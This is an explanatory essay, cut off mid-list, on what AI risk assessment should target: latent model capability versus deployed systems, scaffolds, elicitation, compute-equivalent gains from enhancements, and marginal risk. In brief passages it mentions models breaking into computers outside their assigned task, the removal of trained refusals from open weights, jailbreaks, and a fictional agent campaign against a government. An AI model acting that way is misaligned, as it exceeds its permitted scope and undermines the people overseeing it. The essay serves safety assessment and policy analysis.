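# Latent reasoning ability as the hazard: what AI risk assessment should target when tools and scaffolds are cheap to add

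## Models, scaffolds and the choice of what to assess

AI risk assessment is the work of judging how much harm an AI model could do, or could help people to do, usually before its developer releases it. Assessors have to decide what to examine: the model alone, the product that contains it, or the model in the hands of some particular kind of attacker. The choice matters because a model rarely stays the way its testers found it. Afterwards a developer, a customer or a thief can connect it to a web browser, let it run commands on a computer, give it more time for each task or train it further, and most of these changes cost little next to the original training. One answer is to treat the model's latent reasoning ability as the danger: what it could work out under the best conditions anyone can arrange, whether or not ordinary use shows it. (The phrase does not carry its other meaning here,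 the one in *A Survey on Latent Reasoning* (2025) and *How Do Latent Reasoning Methods Perform Under Weak and Strong Supervision?* (2026), where it names reasoning that a network carries out in its internal states without writing the steps as text.)

### From a file of numbers to an agent

Strictly speaking, a model is only the trained network. The network consists of layers of simple processing units, and a weight is a number that sets the strength of one connection between units. During training, algorithms adjust the weights each time the model makes mistakes (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report 2026*). The weights then stay fixed until somebody trains the model again.

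Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, is a convenient example because anyone may download it. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3 Tech Blog* introduced it in July 2026 as a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. The Indian Express' *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 model weights under custom licence* dates the release of the weights to 27 July and notes that OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, keep theirs secret. The file takes up roughly 1.4 terabytes, according to Digital Trends' *China’s Moonshot just handed developers a near-frontier AI model to download*, so running the model takes a server with several graphics processors rather than an ordinary PC.

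On its own, a language model turns text into more text. Software converts the input into tokens, which are whole numbers that each stand for an entry in the model's vocabulary. The model produces new tokens, and the software turns them back into words. The weights do not store earlier requests, so the software has to resend the earlier conversation with each new request.

On Kimi.com, people use these weights through a chatbot and decide for themselves what to do with its answers. Even this chatbot is more than a model. Bengio and colleagues call GPT-5 a model and ChatGPT a system, which combines several models with a chat page, content processing, web access and links to other applications. A system in this sense includes the permissions and safeguards around a model and the setting in which people use it.

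Kimi Code is a coding agent that uses the same weights. The software that turns a model into an agent is called a scaffold, though many engineers say "harness". *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's equivalent product. The scaffold first assembles a prompt from standing instructions, the user's request, a note on which folders the agent may write to and when it must ask permission, and a list of tools. A tool is an external function that the model can call, such as a command line, a browser or a code interpreter. The model then replies with either a message for the user or a tool call, which is text in a set format that names a tool and specifies what to do with it.

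In Bolin's worked example, a user asks for an architecture diagram to be added to a project's README file, and the model replies with a call to the command line to display that file. The scaffold, not the model, runs the command, appends the file's contents to the prompt and queries the model again. This cycle repeats, sometimes for hundreds of tool calls, until the model replies with a message to the user instead of a tool call. If the text grows too long for the model, the scaffold replaces it with a condensed version.

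The reasoning comes from the model's weights, and the power to act comes from the scaffold. Gertler, Novelli and Floridi (2026) argue in *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* that a language model alone is not an agent, because it lacks the loop, the memory and the tools. They also count a scaffold's restrictions among its components. A sandbox limits what the agent's code can reach, and a permission model determines which actions within those limits need a person's approval. Either can fail while the other holds. For example, a process that never leaves its sandbox can still delete the work inside it. The model and scaffold are also not entirely separate, because developers now train some models with a particular scaffold in mind.

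A working scaffold can be very small. The core agent in *mini-swe-agent*, a free PyPI package from a team at Princeton and Stanford, is about 100 lines of Python, plus a little more code to run it, and its only tool is a command line. Using Google's Gemini 3 Pro, it solved 74% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems that human reviewers had checked for clarity and solvability. The team had put much effort into special tools and interfaces in 2024, but found a year later that stronger models no longer needed most of them.

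Suppose a stranger downloads K3 and fine-tunes it, which means training it further on new examples, with far less computation than the original training took. This changes the weights, so the copy is a slightly different model, and the stranger can run it on their own machine in any scaffold. The download doesn't include Moonshot's chat page or any filters behind it. Bengio and colleagues point out that open-weight models cannot be recalled, that their safeguards are easier to remove, and that people can run them where nobody is monitoring. Companies already build on one another's weights in this way. Rush's *A technical report on Composer 2* describes how Cursor, which makes a code editor, took the earlier Kimi K2.5, continued its basic training on data heavy in code, and then used large-scale reinforcement learning (training by rewarding good results) to make its own coding model. This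 took much more work than most fine-tuning, but Cursor started from weights that others can also download.

### What a test brings out

The same model can get quite different benchmark scores depending on its tools and scaffold. Moonshot AI's model card for K3, *Kimi K3*, reports a score of 43.5 without tools and 56.0 with them on HLE-Full, a collection of very hard academic questions. On DeepSWE, a coding benchmark, K3 scored almost the same in two scaffolds, with 67.5 in Moonshot's own Kimi Code and 67.3 in mini-SWE-agent. Gertler and colleagues cite a larger difference in a test of 50 mobile-software tasks, where Claude Opus 4.5 scored 2% in one coding scaffold and 12% in another, though the comparison did not hold the amount of computation equal. They conclude that a benchmark score measures a model and scaffold together, and that anyone who reports a score should name both.

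SWE-bench addresses this problem with two rankings. The main one compares whole coding systems, however elaborate. The other runs every model inside mini-SWE-agent with only a command line, so differences in score come from the models. Both are sensible measurements, and a risk assessor who wants to know "how good the AI is" has to choose one or find a third.

Elicitation is the attempt to find out what a model can do at its best. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK AI Security Institute, lists the usual methods: prompting the model to break a task into parts, giving it tools, generating many answers and keeping the best, adding an agent scaffold, or having several copies of the model criticise each other's work. Testers may also fine-tune the model. Researchers use the term "post-training enhancements" for any technique that cheaply raises performance after the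 main training.

The institute calls the abilities that these methods bring out latent. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) defines the term more precisely. It counts a capability as present when a model's average score, across many questions and prompt wordings, stays clearly above a baseline and is robust to small changes in phrasing. A capability is latent if prompting or steering (nudging the network's internal states as it runs) is enough to produce it, and absent if the model would need explicit training to acquire it. Fine-tuning is hard to classify under this definition because a little of it may only uncover an ability left by the original training, while a lot may add a new one, and the finished model does not come with a record of which happened.

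### Hazard, risk and two ways for reasoning to do harm

Safety engineers separate hazard from risk. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) gives the standard definitions: a hazard is a potential source of harm, and risk combines the probability that harm occurs with its severity. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) breaks risk down further, as

Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability,

where the multiplication signs only indicate that the factors interact. A model that can find flaws in banking software is a hazard wherever its weights sit. How much risk it creates depends also on who can use it, how many banks run the flawed software and how quickly they repair it.

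Whether an ability stored in a model's weights counts as a "hazard" is disputed. In *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) define a hazard as a situation that could give rise to harm, such as a syringe pump running at the wrong rate. By that standard, they write, the dangerous capabilities that AI companies test for are not hazards. They call work on a model's general abilities "upstream" safety, and the older practice of examining a product where people use it "downstream" safety. To illustrate downstream safety, they describe a humanoid robot. In a care home, where frail people move unpredictably, it needs limits on its force, while in a factory the best protection may be a reliable way to switch off its autonomy before maintenance staff come near. The objection is partly about words, since an ability does count as a hazard if the term means a "potential source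 of harm". But it also includes the substantive claim that nobody can tell how dangerous a component is without knowing what it will be part of.

Reasoning ability might be dangerous in two ways, which call for different evidence. The first is that a model's text alone can help someone do harm. Bengio and colleagues report that AI systems can supply details about pathogens and expert-level laboratory instructions, and that in 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological or chemical weapons. This requires no scaffold, because the person reading the answer carries out the actions. The second claim is that reasoning which looks harmless in a chat window becomes harmful because tools are easy to add. For example, a model that can explain how a class of software flaw works may be able to search a real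 program for such flaws and try to exploit them when it runs in a loop with a command line. The second claim is at issue here, and it depends much more on facts about scaffolds.

### A notation for the disagreement

Some notation helps to say what those facts are. It is only an illustration. Let H(m, s) be the harm that model m enables within scaffold s. The hazard of m at budget b is then the largest H over all the scaffolds that b can buy:

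hazard(m, b) = max H(m, s), taken over every s that costs at most b.

Nobody has computed such a number, and real harms do not all lie on one scale. "Scaffold" must also cover tools, running time and repeated attempts here, since money buys those as well. Gertler and colleagues give a harmless example of how budget affects results. A model prompted to make a computer game worked alone for 20 minutes, at a cost of $9, and produced a broken game. Given the same prompt in a fuller scaffold with several agents, it took 6 hours and $200 and produced a working game.

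Anything that can be done with a smaller budget can also be done with a larger one, so the hazard never falls as b grows. A test in one scaffold gives a lower bound on the hazard. If K3's exam scores stood for harm, a tester who had tried it only without tools would have recorded 43.5 for a model capable of at least 56.0. Restrictions in a scaffold also lower H only for that scaffold. Gertler and colleagues report preliminary experiments in which OpenAI found that its models' measured tendency to break into computers outside their assigned task could fall more than a hundredfold under the scaffold and instructions of a finished product, compared with a research set-up. That is a large gain for users of the product, but it does not restrict a person who holds the weights and writes a different scaffold. With a closed model, such as OpenAI's, an outsider can use only the scaffolds that the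 company's service allows.

The dispute over what to assess depends on four questions of fact, one of which is how much H varies with s. K3's coding score varied little between two scaffolds. If H varied that little everywhere, a test in any competent scaffold would give nearly the same answer, and choosing between testing models and testing systems would matter less than it seems to. If H varies as much as the score of Claude Opus 4.5 did, a single test can be badly misleading.

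Testers may not find the scaffold that gets the most out of a model, because they try only a handful in the weeks before a release. People who obtain the model later have years to try others, including methods invented after the testing. A low result is reassuring only to the extent that the testers' best scaffold performs nearly as well as the best one that others will find.

A weak model might still pose a high hazard if a well-designed system compensates by dividing the problem into small pieces, making thousands of attempts and checking each one automatically. Rules that apply only to the most capable models would then miss part of the danger, and keeping the strongest models' weights secret would provide less safety than it appears to.

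Lastly, m itself can change. Someone with the weights can spend part of b on fine-tuning and the rest on a scaffold, so the maximum has to run over every altered model within reach as well as every scaffold. How much fine-tuning raises the maximum depends on whether light training can create a dangerous ability or only uncover an existing one, and on how much of b it takes to remove a model's trained refusals.

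There are three main positions on what to assess. Some would assess the underlying capability by measuring the maximum at a generous budget, because they expect somebody to build the better scaffold eventually. Others would assess the deployed system, using H for the scaffold actually in use and considering the people exposed to it and the defences in place. They hold, with McDermid and colleagues, that risk has no definite size outside a context. A third group would assess the model against specific kinds of attacker, setting b to each kind's skill, knowledge and computing power and adding a safety margin for what such attackers may be able to do later. The AI Security Institute already uses elicitation experiments to address these differences between attackers.

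## The case for assessing the model's underlying capability

People who want assessors to look past the product to the model itself start from the gap in cost between training a model and turning it into an agent. Their argument is scattered over several papers from 2023. Put together, it has five premises:

1. Reasoning ability is the scarce part of a dangerous AI system.
2. The other parts (tools, prompts, scaffolds, light fine-tuning) are cheap and keep improving.
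3. People outside the developer add these parts after the assessment.
4. Nobody can list in advance everything that they will add.
5. Nobody can recall weights that a developer has released or a thief has copied.

On this view, an assessor should judge a model by what it could do with the best additions anyone is likely to make, even if no existing product includes them.

All five premises are empirical, although the fourth is partly a point of logic and the fifth is hardly in doubt for published weights. The conclusion also needs a rule about how cautious to be, which no experiment can supply. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane et al., 2023) proposes that a developer should treat a model as highly dangerous if it is capable enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that it is misaligned (roughly, that it applies its abilities harmfully without being asked).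 Someone could accept all five premises and still reject that assumption, for instance because they think safeguards will stop most misuse.

### Tool AI and agent AI

The idea that a harmless-looking model can have a dangerous ability grew out of an older argument about whether AI needs to act at all. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) assessed a charity that worried about superhuman AI, and thought it had overlooked a safer design, which he called a tool. His example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one but leaves the driving to the user. A tool calculates which action would maximise some quantity, given the existing data, then shows the user that action and the reasons for it. An agent makes the same calculation but then carries out the action.

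Karnofsky argued that wherever programmers can separate the calculation from the instruction to act on it, they can leave the instruction out and build a tool. He expected this to remain possible for very intelligent software. But another programmer could then add the instruction, and the difficult part, the calculation, would already be done. Karnofsky had heard a version of this objection, that people racing for power would build agents anyway. He replied that the remedy would then be security measures to stop people from launching unsafe agents. The capability view recommends something similar today.

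In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern gave two reasons to expect tools to become agents. The first is economic. If a human overseer accounts for half the delay in a trading program's decisions, improving the program can at most double its speed, so traders have a strong incentive to remove the overseer. The second is that a system will often reach better answers if it can choose which data to look at, how long to compute, and when to consult an external memory, other software or the internet. An agent can also report its answer without acting on it, so in principle the best agent is never worse than the best tool. *Tools want to become agents* adds that if someone asks a clever tool for the best plan to reach a goal, the plan may well be to use the tool itself as an agent.

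*LLMs as a planning overhang* describes large language models as tools that pose no direct existential threat but would speed things up for agents once those arrive. On this view, planning ability accumulates in the models before the agents that use it exist.

Gwern's argument about intelligence is a problem for the first premise, though. If choosing data and using external software makes a system cleverer, then some of its reasoning ability comes from the loop around the model rather than the weights. An assessor who only asks the model questions would miss that part. This is one reason Shevlane and colleagues want developers to test models both with and without tools, and to bring out latent capabilities through prompt engineering or fine-tuning.

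### How well the premises hold up

The argument that reasoning is scarce rests mostly on the cost of creating models. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) put the cost of creating the most advanced models of the time at tens of millions of dollars, and observed that running a finished model is vastly cheaper. Many more people can therefore afford to misuse such a model than to make one. The mini-swe-agent scaffold, which is only 100 lines long, is consistent with this argument.

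But strong reasoning ability doesn't stay scarce. Anderljung and colleagues found that developers commonly reproduced or improved on newly announced results within one to two years, even when the original was available only through a company's service. DeepMind had Gopher, which beat OpenAI's GPT-3 on many benchmarks, about seven months after GPT-3 was announced. Reasoning may also not be the only thing that is scarce. Shevlane and colleagues concede that well-resourced terrorist groups determined to do extreme harm often fail. A group that wants a biological weapon needs materials and laboratory skill as well as a plan, and a scaffold doesn't supply the materials or the skill. The premise that reasoning is the scarce part is more convincing for attacks on software, where a command line may be all the equipment the model needs. Even there, anyone who thinks a well-built system can make up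 for a weak model rejects that premise.

There is good historical evidence that outsiders add tools and techniques to a model after its release. Anderljung and colleagues list five techniques that can unlock new abilities at that stage, most of them familiar from elicitation. The best example is "chain of thought" prompting, which asks the model to reason step by step and does not change its weights. According to Shevlane and colleagues, GPT-3 had existed for many months before researchers showed how much this prompting improved its performance.

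A developer can unlock an ability in a model through an ordinary business decision, without any new technique. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) describes a fictional company that raises the number of prompts its customers may send per hour. Users had already been experimenting with agent programs, but these kept stalling a few minutes into each hour. The higher limit makes them practical, start-ups package them for the public, and journalists later find such agents running a campaign to destabilise a small country's government.

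Anderljung and colleagues think it nearly impossible to test a general-purpose model exhaustively, because the set of tasks it might do well is so vast. They compare the model to a carpenter, whose abilities depend on the tools she has. Tools improve, and companies may start to make them specifically for models. Even if testers cannot list next year's techniques, they might know roughly how much such techniques tend to add to a model's abilities. If that amount has a limit, a safety margin will cover the unknown techniques too, so this argument depends more on whether there is a limit than on whether anyone can write the list.

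LLaMA, a language model that Meta announced in February 2023, was an early illustration of the last premise, that nobody can recall the weights. Meta offered the weights only to researchers who applied for them. Anderljung and colleagues report that within a week, users had posted them on several websites. O'Brien and colleagues write that when a deployed model turns out to be dangerous, its developer can block particular users, limit how often they can call the model, remove features, forbid some uses or shut the model down. For open-source models, they write, these measures are "largely unenforceable".

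The argument is considerably stronger for open-weight models than for closed ones. The developer of a closed model can correct a mistaken assessment if it notices the problem in time, so its first assessment does not have to foresee everything. It would lose that option if the model were stolen, which, as Anderljung and colleagues point out, can happen before deployment. The strength of the argument for closed models therefore depends on how well developers guard them.

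### Measuring the gains

That leaves the claim that the additions are cheap and effective, which is also the easiest of the five to put a number on. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, made the first attempt. They sorted post-training enhancements into five types:

- Tool enhancements teach a model to use something new, such as a web browser.
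- Prompting enhancements change the text that the model receives, for example by including solved examples.
- Scaffolding enhancements are programs that structure the model's reasoning and pass information between copies of it.
- Solution-choice enhancements generate many candidate answers and select one.
- Data enhancements produce more or better material for fine-tuning.

These help with different tasks, and five points on a mathematics test cannot be compared directly with five points on a quiz. Davidson and colleagues therefore converted every improvement into a common unit, the amount of extra training computation that would have produced the same improvement. They call this the compute-equivalent gain and define it in four steps:

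1. Train a model with an amount of computation C, used as efficiently as possible, and record its score p.
2. Add the enhancement to a model trained with the same C, and record the new score p*.
3. Estimate C′, the training computation that a model without the enhancement would need to reach p*.
4. The compute-equivalent gain is C′/C.

A gain of 5 means that the enhancement did as much for the score as training with five times the computation.

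Davidson and colleagues used results from published papers instead of running their own experiments. They looked for cases where a small model with an enhancement beat a larger model without it. In one paper, on mathematical word problems, researchers fine-tuned a version of GPT-3 to act as a verifier, which rated 100 candidate solutions so that the system could submit the best. With the verifier, a model of 6 billion parameters outperformed one of 175 billion without it. The larger model had taken about 26 times as much computation to train, so the gain from the verifier is equivalent to more than a 26-fold increase in training computation. Most of the estimates are lower bounds like this one, because the papers did not include an unenhanced model whose performance exactly matched that of the enhanced one.

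The table gives one example of each type, with the figures from Davidson and colleagues.

| Type | Example | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training computation | Cost of each answer, compared with before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool | Toolformer, fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine, a calendar and other tools | Over 20 on tests of facts, mathematics and dates | About 0.1% | Unchanged |
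| Prompting | Chain of thought | Over 9 on many benchmarks | None | 10 times |
| Scaffolding | LATS, an agent that explores a tree of possible actions | Over 10 on a programming benchmark | None | About 80 times |
| Solution choice | The verifier for word problems | Over 26 on a mathematics benchmark | About 0.05% | 200 times |
| Data | Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned scientific papers | About 5 on science benchmarks, over 67 on mathematics | About 10% | Unchanged |

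Most of the enhancements they surveyed improved performance more than a fivefold increase in training computation would, and some more than a twentyfold increase would. The commonly quoted figure, a gain equivalent to 5 to 20 times the training computation for less than 1% of the training cost, comes from Epoch AI's summary of the same title, which also gives a typical range of 5 to 30 times. The enhancements typically cost less than 1%, but cleaning the scientific papers and training on them cost about 10%, and having a small model learn from a larger one cost about 2.5%.

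Many organisations could afford even the exceptions. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate of about $50 million for the computation that trained GPT-4. One per cent of that is $500,000, and 0.01%, roughly the share needed to teach GPT-3 to use a web browser, would be $5,000. These sums leave out labour, which can be considerable, and the cost of running the enhanced model, which matters much more to a company with millions of customers than to an attacker who needs one good answer.

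### What the estimates leave out

Davidson and colleagues acknowledge several weaknesses in their estimates. In two cases the small and the large model came from different families, so the enhancement may not explain the whole difference. In many others the developers had not trained the models efficiently. The estimate for chain of thought, for example, relies on Google's PaLM, whose largest version had received too little training for its size. This understated the benefit of extra computation and so inflated the estimated gain from prompting. When Davidson and colleagues repeated the calculation with newer models, they found much smaller gains. Researchers also tend to report the benchmarks on which their technique works best.

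A high gain can even mean that the comparison no longer works. If more training barely improves the score on a test, any improvement corresponds to an enormous amount of computation. Fitting a simple trend line gave a gain of 1.2 million on one mathematics benchmark for fine-tuning on the cleaned papers combined with majority voting (generating many answers and submitting the most common one). Davidson and colleagues regard some of these estimates as implausible.

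A worse problem for risk assessment is that the method hardly works for agent scaffolds, the additions that most worry people who hold the capability view. No amount of extra training would let a bare model match an agent on tasks that require running code or browsing the web, so the ratio C′/C has no meaning for those tasks. Davidson and colleagues could estimate the gain from LATS on short programming problems because a bare model can attempt them too, but they had no such estimate for an agent that plans and carries out chemical experiments. Their benchmarks also did not measure dangerous abilities, so a reader has to assume that gains in school mathematics carry over to, say, breaking into computers.

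In a later study, METR (2024), an organisation that tests AI models, built agents on several versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 and gave them a mixed set of moderately easy tasks. OpenAI's further training of GPT-4 had raised the agents' success rate by 26 percentage points, about as much as the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. METR's changes to the prompts and tools added less, and that gain could have been due to chance. Davidson and colleagues, by contrast, had mostly compared enhanced models with rather bare ones. If a developer has made the easy improvements before the assessment, an outsider has less left to find.

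However, METR's effort was modest, and METR still recommends a safety margin, partly because someone might steal the weights. Davidson and colleagues also noticed that larger models often benefit more from enhancements than smaller ones do, so a small gain on GPT-4 is weak evidence about how much its successors would gain.

### A factor of 4 below the threshold

Suppose that a developer has set a capability threshold for finding software flaws, and estimates that a model trained with computation T would reach it. Its new model performs like one trained with T/4. That looks comfortable, since the company would have to quadruple its training run to reach the threshold. A customer then adds a single enhancement with a compute-equivalent gain of 5. The model now performs like one trained with

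5 × T/4 = 1.25T,

which is over the threshold. To be safe against any one enhancement worth a factor g, the model would have had to test below T/g, which is T/5 here and T/20 for the stronger enhancements in the survey. All this assumes that the gain applies to finding software flaws. If the enhancement is a calculator, it probably doesn't, and the model stays at about T/4.

What if the customer adds a second enhancement, also worth 5? Simple multiplication gives 25 × T/4, or 6.25T. But the second factor of 5 came from a test on a model without the first enhancement, and it may shrink once the first is in place. If G(A) is the gain from enhancement A alone, and G(B given A) is the further gain from adding B to a model that already has A, then

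G(A and B) = G(A) × G(B given A).

Multiplying the two published figures is correct only if G(B given A) equals G(B). Often the two aren't equal, because two enhancements can correct the same mistakes. Suppose a model fails 60 problems out of 100. Step-by-step prompting alone would fix 20 of them, and a calculator alone would also fix 20. But 15 of the problems, where the model slipped in its arithmetic, would be fixed by either one, so using both would fix 25 problems rather than 40.

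The studies that Davidson and colleagues reviewed contain some real cases. On GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems, fine-tuning on cleaned papers gave a factor of about 5, and adding majority voting raised the total only to about 6. In the example above, this would put the model at 1.5T instead of 6.25T. Another case is AlphaCode, a DeepMind system for programming contests. Its makers added six enhancements one after another to a model with a billion parameters, and the share of problems it solved rose from 6.7% to 12.2%. Three of the six slightly lowered the score.

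Some enhancements may also improve a model more in combination than they would separately. An agent loop, for example, is of little use until the model has a tool to call. Davidson and colleagues suspect that returns usually diminish when several enhancements serve the same task, but they had too little data to be sure. They also left open whether the total gain has a limit. Without an answer, a developer who wants a safety margin that covers every future combination has to guess how large to make it.

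Even so, Davidson and colleagues draw several conclusions for policy. Testers should use the best enhancements available and treat the result as a lower bound. Developers should keep a safety buffer, so that protective measures begin at a level of ability below the one that causes concern. The paper cites a 2023 Anthropic policy that counted a task as passed if the model succeeded 10% of the time and a threshold as met if it passed half the tasks. A developer that watches how customers use its model, and can stop a risky enhancement, may need less of a buffer. Rules that apply only to large training runs will not cover enhancements, because these need so little computation.

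### Would any general-purpose model pass?

The main objection to the capability view is that if the assessor assumes a malicious user and the best possible scaffold, every useful model seems to count as dangerous, and the assessment no longer separates one model from another. A model that can write clear prose can write propaganda, and one that can repair a program can help to attack it. Anderljung and colleagues acknowledge that whether an output is harmful may depend almost entirely on a context that the developer cannot see.

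Supporters of this view give two replies. First, Shevlane and colleagues are concerned with harms such as tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and most misuse of a general-purpose model does far less harm. For a model capable of harm on that scale, they ask for very strong controls against misuse and very strong evidence that it will behave as intended, rather than a ban. Second, Anderljung and colleagues would count a capability as dangerous only if access to the model significantly raises the risk of harm over what people could do without it. If instructions for a weapon are already easy to find, a model that repeats them adds little risk.

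The reply largely succeeds. In 2023 Anderljung and colleagues judged that the models then in use did not yet appear to have capabilities this severe, so general-purpose models did not fail the standard at that time. The standard became harder to meet in 2025, once several developers could no longer rule out that their models would help novices make weapons, and a working test should become harder to meet as models improve.

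To know what a model adds, however, an assessor has to look beyond its weights to what people can already do with search engines, textbooks and other models, and to how well society can defend itself. The same model could count as dangerous one year and not the next because a rival has released something equally capable. Anderljung and colleagues accept this, and write that understanding capabilities is not enough without attention to the institutions around them. Assessors who target capability therefore need some of the facts about context that their opponents emphasise, although they use them to set the threshold rather than to excuse a particular product.

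The worst case also needs a limit on the attacker's spending. With unlimited money, a user could keep training even a weak model until it matched the best in the world, so every set of weights would be equally dangerous. Shevlane and colleagues do not specify a limit. One possibility, based on figures from Davidson and colleagues, is about 1% of the original training cost. That would cover most of the enhancements they studied and exclude anyone who is in effect building a new model.

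## The case for assessing the deployed system

Anderljung and colleagues treat the context that a developer cannot see as a complication, but Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) build their whole case on it in *AI safety is not a model property*. They write that, with a few exceptions, safety questions about a model are meaningless until someone specifies where and how people will use it. On this view, an assessor should examine the product, its users and the defences around it, and expect to learn much less from the model alone.

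### What the model never sees

The argument is mainly about misuse. Whether a request is harmful often depends on facts outside the request, and a user with bad intentions leaves out the incriminating ones. A harmful request can then be word for word the same as a harmless one, so the model has to answer both or refuse both. When the task is as ordinary as writing an email, refusing both would block too many harmless requests. Defences against misuse therefore must be mainly outside the model, where the missing facts are visible.

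Phishing is the clearest example. In their own small tests, Narayanan and Kapoor found that language models could use public information about a person to write them a persuasive phishing email. But the email itself is unremarkable, since it only mentions an urgent deadline and asks the recipient to click on a link. The malicious part is the web page behind the link, which the model has no access to. To stop the model from writing such emails, a developer would have to stop it from writing emails at all. An email scanner or a blocklist of known bad web addresses, however, can check the link.

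The phisher doesn't need a jailbreak (a prompt that gets a model to ignore its trained refusals), because nothing in the request breaks a rule. Developers may eventually fix jailbreaks, but this is a different problem.

Bioweapons are a similar example. In 2024 Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that information on creating pathogens was already easy to find online, and that most would-be attackers would be stopped by the difficulty of obtaining materials, growing cells without killing them or catching an infection, and spreading the result. A model might help with those steps, but most of the questions would be about synthetic biology in general, so the only way to ensure that it never helped an attacker would be to make it refuse all bioengineering questions. The biological safeguards that developers added in 2025 suggest that the claim about information has held up less well than the claim that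 harm depends on context.

The argument is also weaker for agents than for chatbots. An agent that runs a whole phishing campaign also builds the web page, so the incriminating facts pass through the model. An attacker can hide them again by splitting the work between separate sessions, but this takes effort and makes the agent less convenient to use.

Narayanan and Kapoor allow some exceptions. They think developers should train models to refuse requests for child sexual abuse material because it is harmful however it is used, and they put memorised copyrighted text in the same category. They also agree that testing models makes sense when the worry is people relying on bad legal or medical advice. They originally listed non-consensual sexual images as another exception, but withdrew it after a reader pointed out that a model cannot determine whether the subject consented. They still think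 it worthwhile for a developer to have its model refuse to generate any nude images, which is a much smaller restriction than refusing to write any emails.

That correction makes the argument largely a matter of cost. Let p be the share of requests of some type that are harmful, h the harm avoided by refusing one of those, and b the benefit lost by refusing a harmless one. Refusing every request of that type is worthwhile when

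p × h > (1 − p) × b.

The model needs no context to follow such a rule. If one request in a million is harmful and each harmless answer is worth a dollar, refusal is worthwhile once h, the damage from answering a harmful request, exceeds about a million dollars. Few phishing emails do that much damage, but help with a weapon that could kill thousands of people would justify refusal, provided that refusing prevents the harm and doesn't just send the person to a search engine. This calculation gives some support to O'Keefe's reply, in *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, that some safety measures belong at the model level.

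### Early warning and marginal risk

Narayanan and Kapoor make four recommendations:

- Put defences against misuse mainly outside the model, at the places where attackers use its output.
- Assess marginal risk, which is what a model adds to the risk from existing models and other technology.
- Use red teaming (deliberate attempts to get harmful results from a system) as an early warning of what attackers will soon be able to do.
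- Let third parties lead the red teaming.

Narayanan and Kapoor see little point in red teaming to find out whether people can misuse a model, since the answer is always yes. They think it is more useful to find out whether AI can now automate a whole attack, from studying the victim's social media profiles to concealing the traces. Testers would have to build strong attack systems to do this, and a developer has good reason not to, because success would show that its model helps hackers and the developer would have no way to prevent it. Third parties have interests too. Narayanan and Kapoor note that a small number of effective altruism organisations had funded the groups behind much of the early evidence on biological risk.

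People who hold the capability view would also build the best attack system they could and see how far it got. They would use the result to decide what controls the model needs, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor would use it to tell defenders what to prepare for.

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) gives a method for assessing marginal risk, which it defines as the extent to which an open-weight model increases the risk from intentional misuse beyond closed models and older technology such as web search. An assessor takes one type of misuse at a time and asks what people can already do without the model, which defences already exist, and what evidence shows that the model changes the outcome. A study showing that a model can explain how to grow a pathogen does not measure marginal risk unless it also tests people who have only the internet.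 Even that comparison can be too narrow. Narayanan and Kapoor credit OpenAI with making the comparison in a study of biological threats, but object that a few hours of looking for information is a small part of making a weapon.

Kapoor and colleagues applied their framework to seven types of misuse, including scams, disinformation and bioweapons, and found that earlier studies mostly did not establish the marginal risk. Researchers had often disagreed because they studied different parts of the problem under different assumptions. The evidence suggested that the marginal risk was low for automated detection of software flaws, but Narayanan and Kapoor report that it was substantial for sexual images made without consent.

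The judgement on software flaws dates from February 2024 and is too old to rely on now. OpenAI writes in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that its models can find and exploit weaknesses across several computer systems if safeguards are insufficient, and it expects open models to catch up soon. Kapoor and colleagues had said that marginal risk would change as models and defences changed.

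Assessing marginal risk can also allow total risk to grow substantially if the baseline moves with every release. Suppose each new model adds 10% to the total risk and assessors accept each increase because it is small. After ten releases, the total has grown by a factor of 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6. Assessors can avoid this by also comparing each model with a fixed baseline, such as the technology available in a particular year.

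### Components and interactions

Safety engineers reach a similar conclusion. McDermid and colleagues describe how hard it is to assess a part before its use is known. A car industry standard lets engineers analyse a part "out of context", before anyone knows which vehicle it will go into. One of the researchers advised on a flat electric motor for cars. A manufacturer might fit one motor to each wheel, one to the rear axle and one to each front wheel, or motors at the rear only. Covering every arrangement was more complex than analysing one actual design, even though the motor had only a handful of possible arrangements, far fewer than a language model has.

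McDermid and colleagues apply the same reasoning to autonomy, one of the dangerous capabilities that Google DeepMind tests for. A model that can acquire resources and run copies of itself might be a common cause of many harms, but it might also be used to produce pictures of cats or search for signs of cancer. Only a "downstream" assessment, made in the setting where the model is used, could distinguish these cases, and AI companies mostly run "upstream" tests.

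Harm can also arise when every part works as its designers intended. Some engineers therefore use STPA (Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis), which looks for dangerous interactions as well as broken parts. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, argues that AI companies need a method like this. Their safety frameworks mention workshops and discussions with experts, but describe no systematic way of finding hazards. A model in use is surrounded by input filters, output monitors, identity checks, content moderation and incident procedures, and an analyst who examines each of them separately can miss how they interact.

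STPA has four stages. A company that lets an AI agent answer customers' emails might use it as follows:

1. The analysts name the losses they want to prevent, such as a leak of private data, and the hazards that could lead to them. A hazard here is a state of the whole system that leads to a loss under the worst conditions outside it, for example "the agent sends one customer's records to another". Turning the hazard round gives a constraint: the agent must not do that.
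2. They draw a diagram of who or what controls what. The agent sends emails, a filter can block them, and a manager can suspend the agent. The diagram also shows what information each controller gets back.
3. They examine every control action and ask how it could become unsafe. The manager might fail to suspend the agent, suspend it when nothing is wrong, suspend it too late, or keep it suspended for the wrong length of time.
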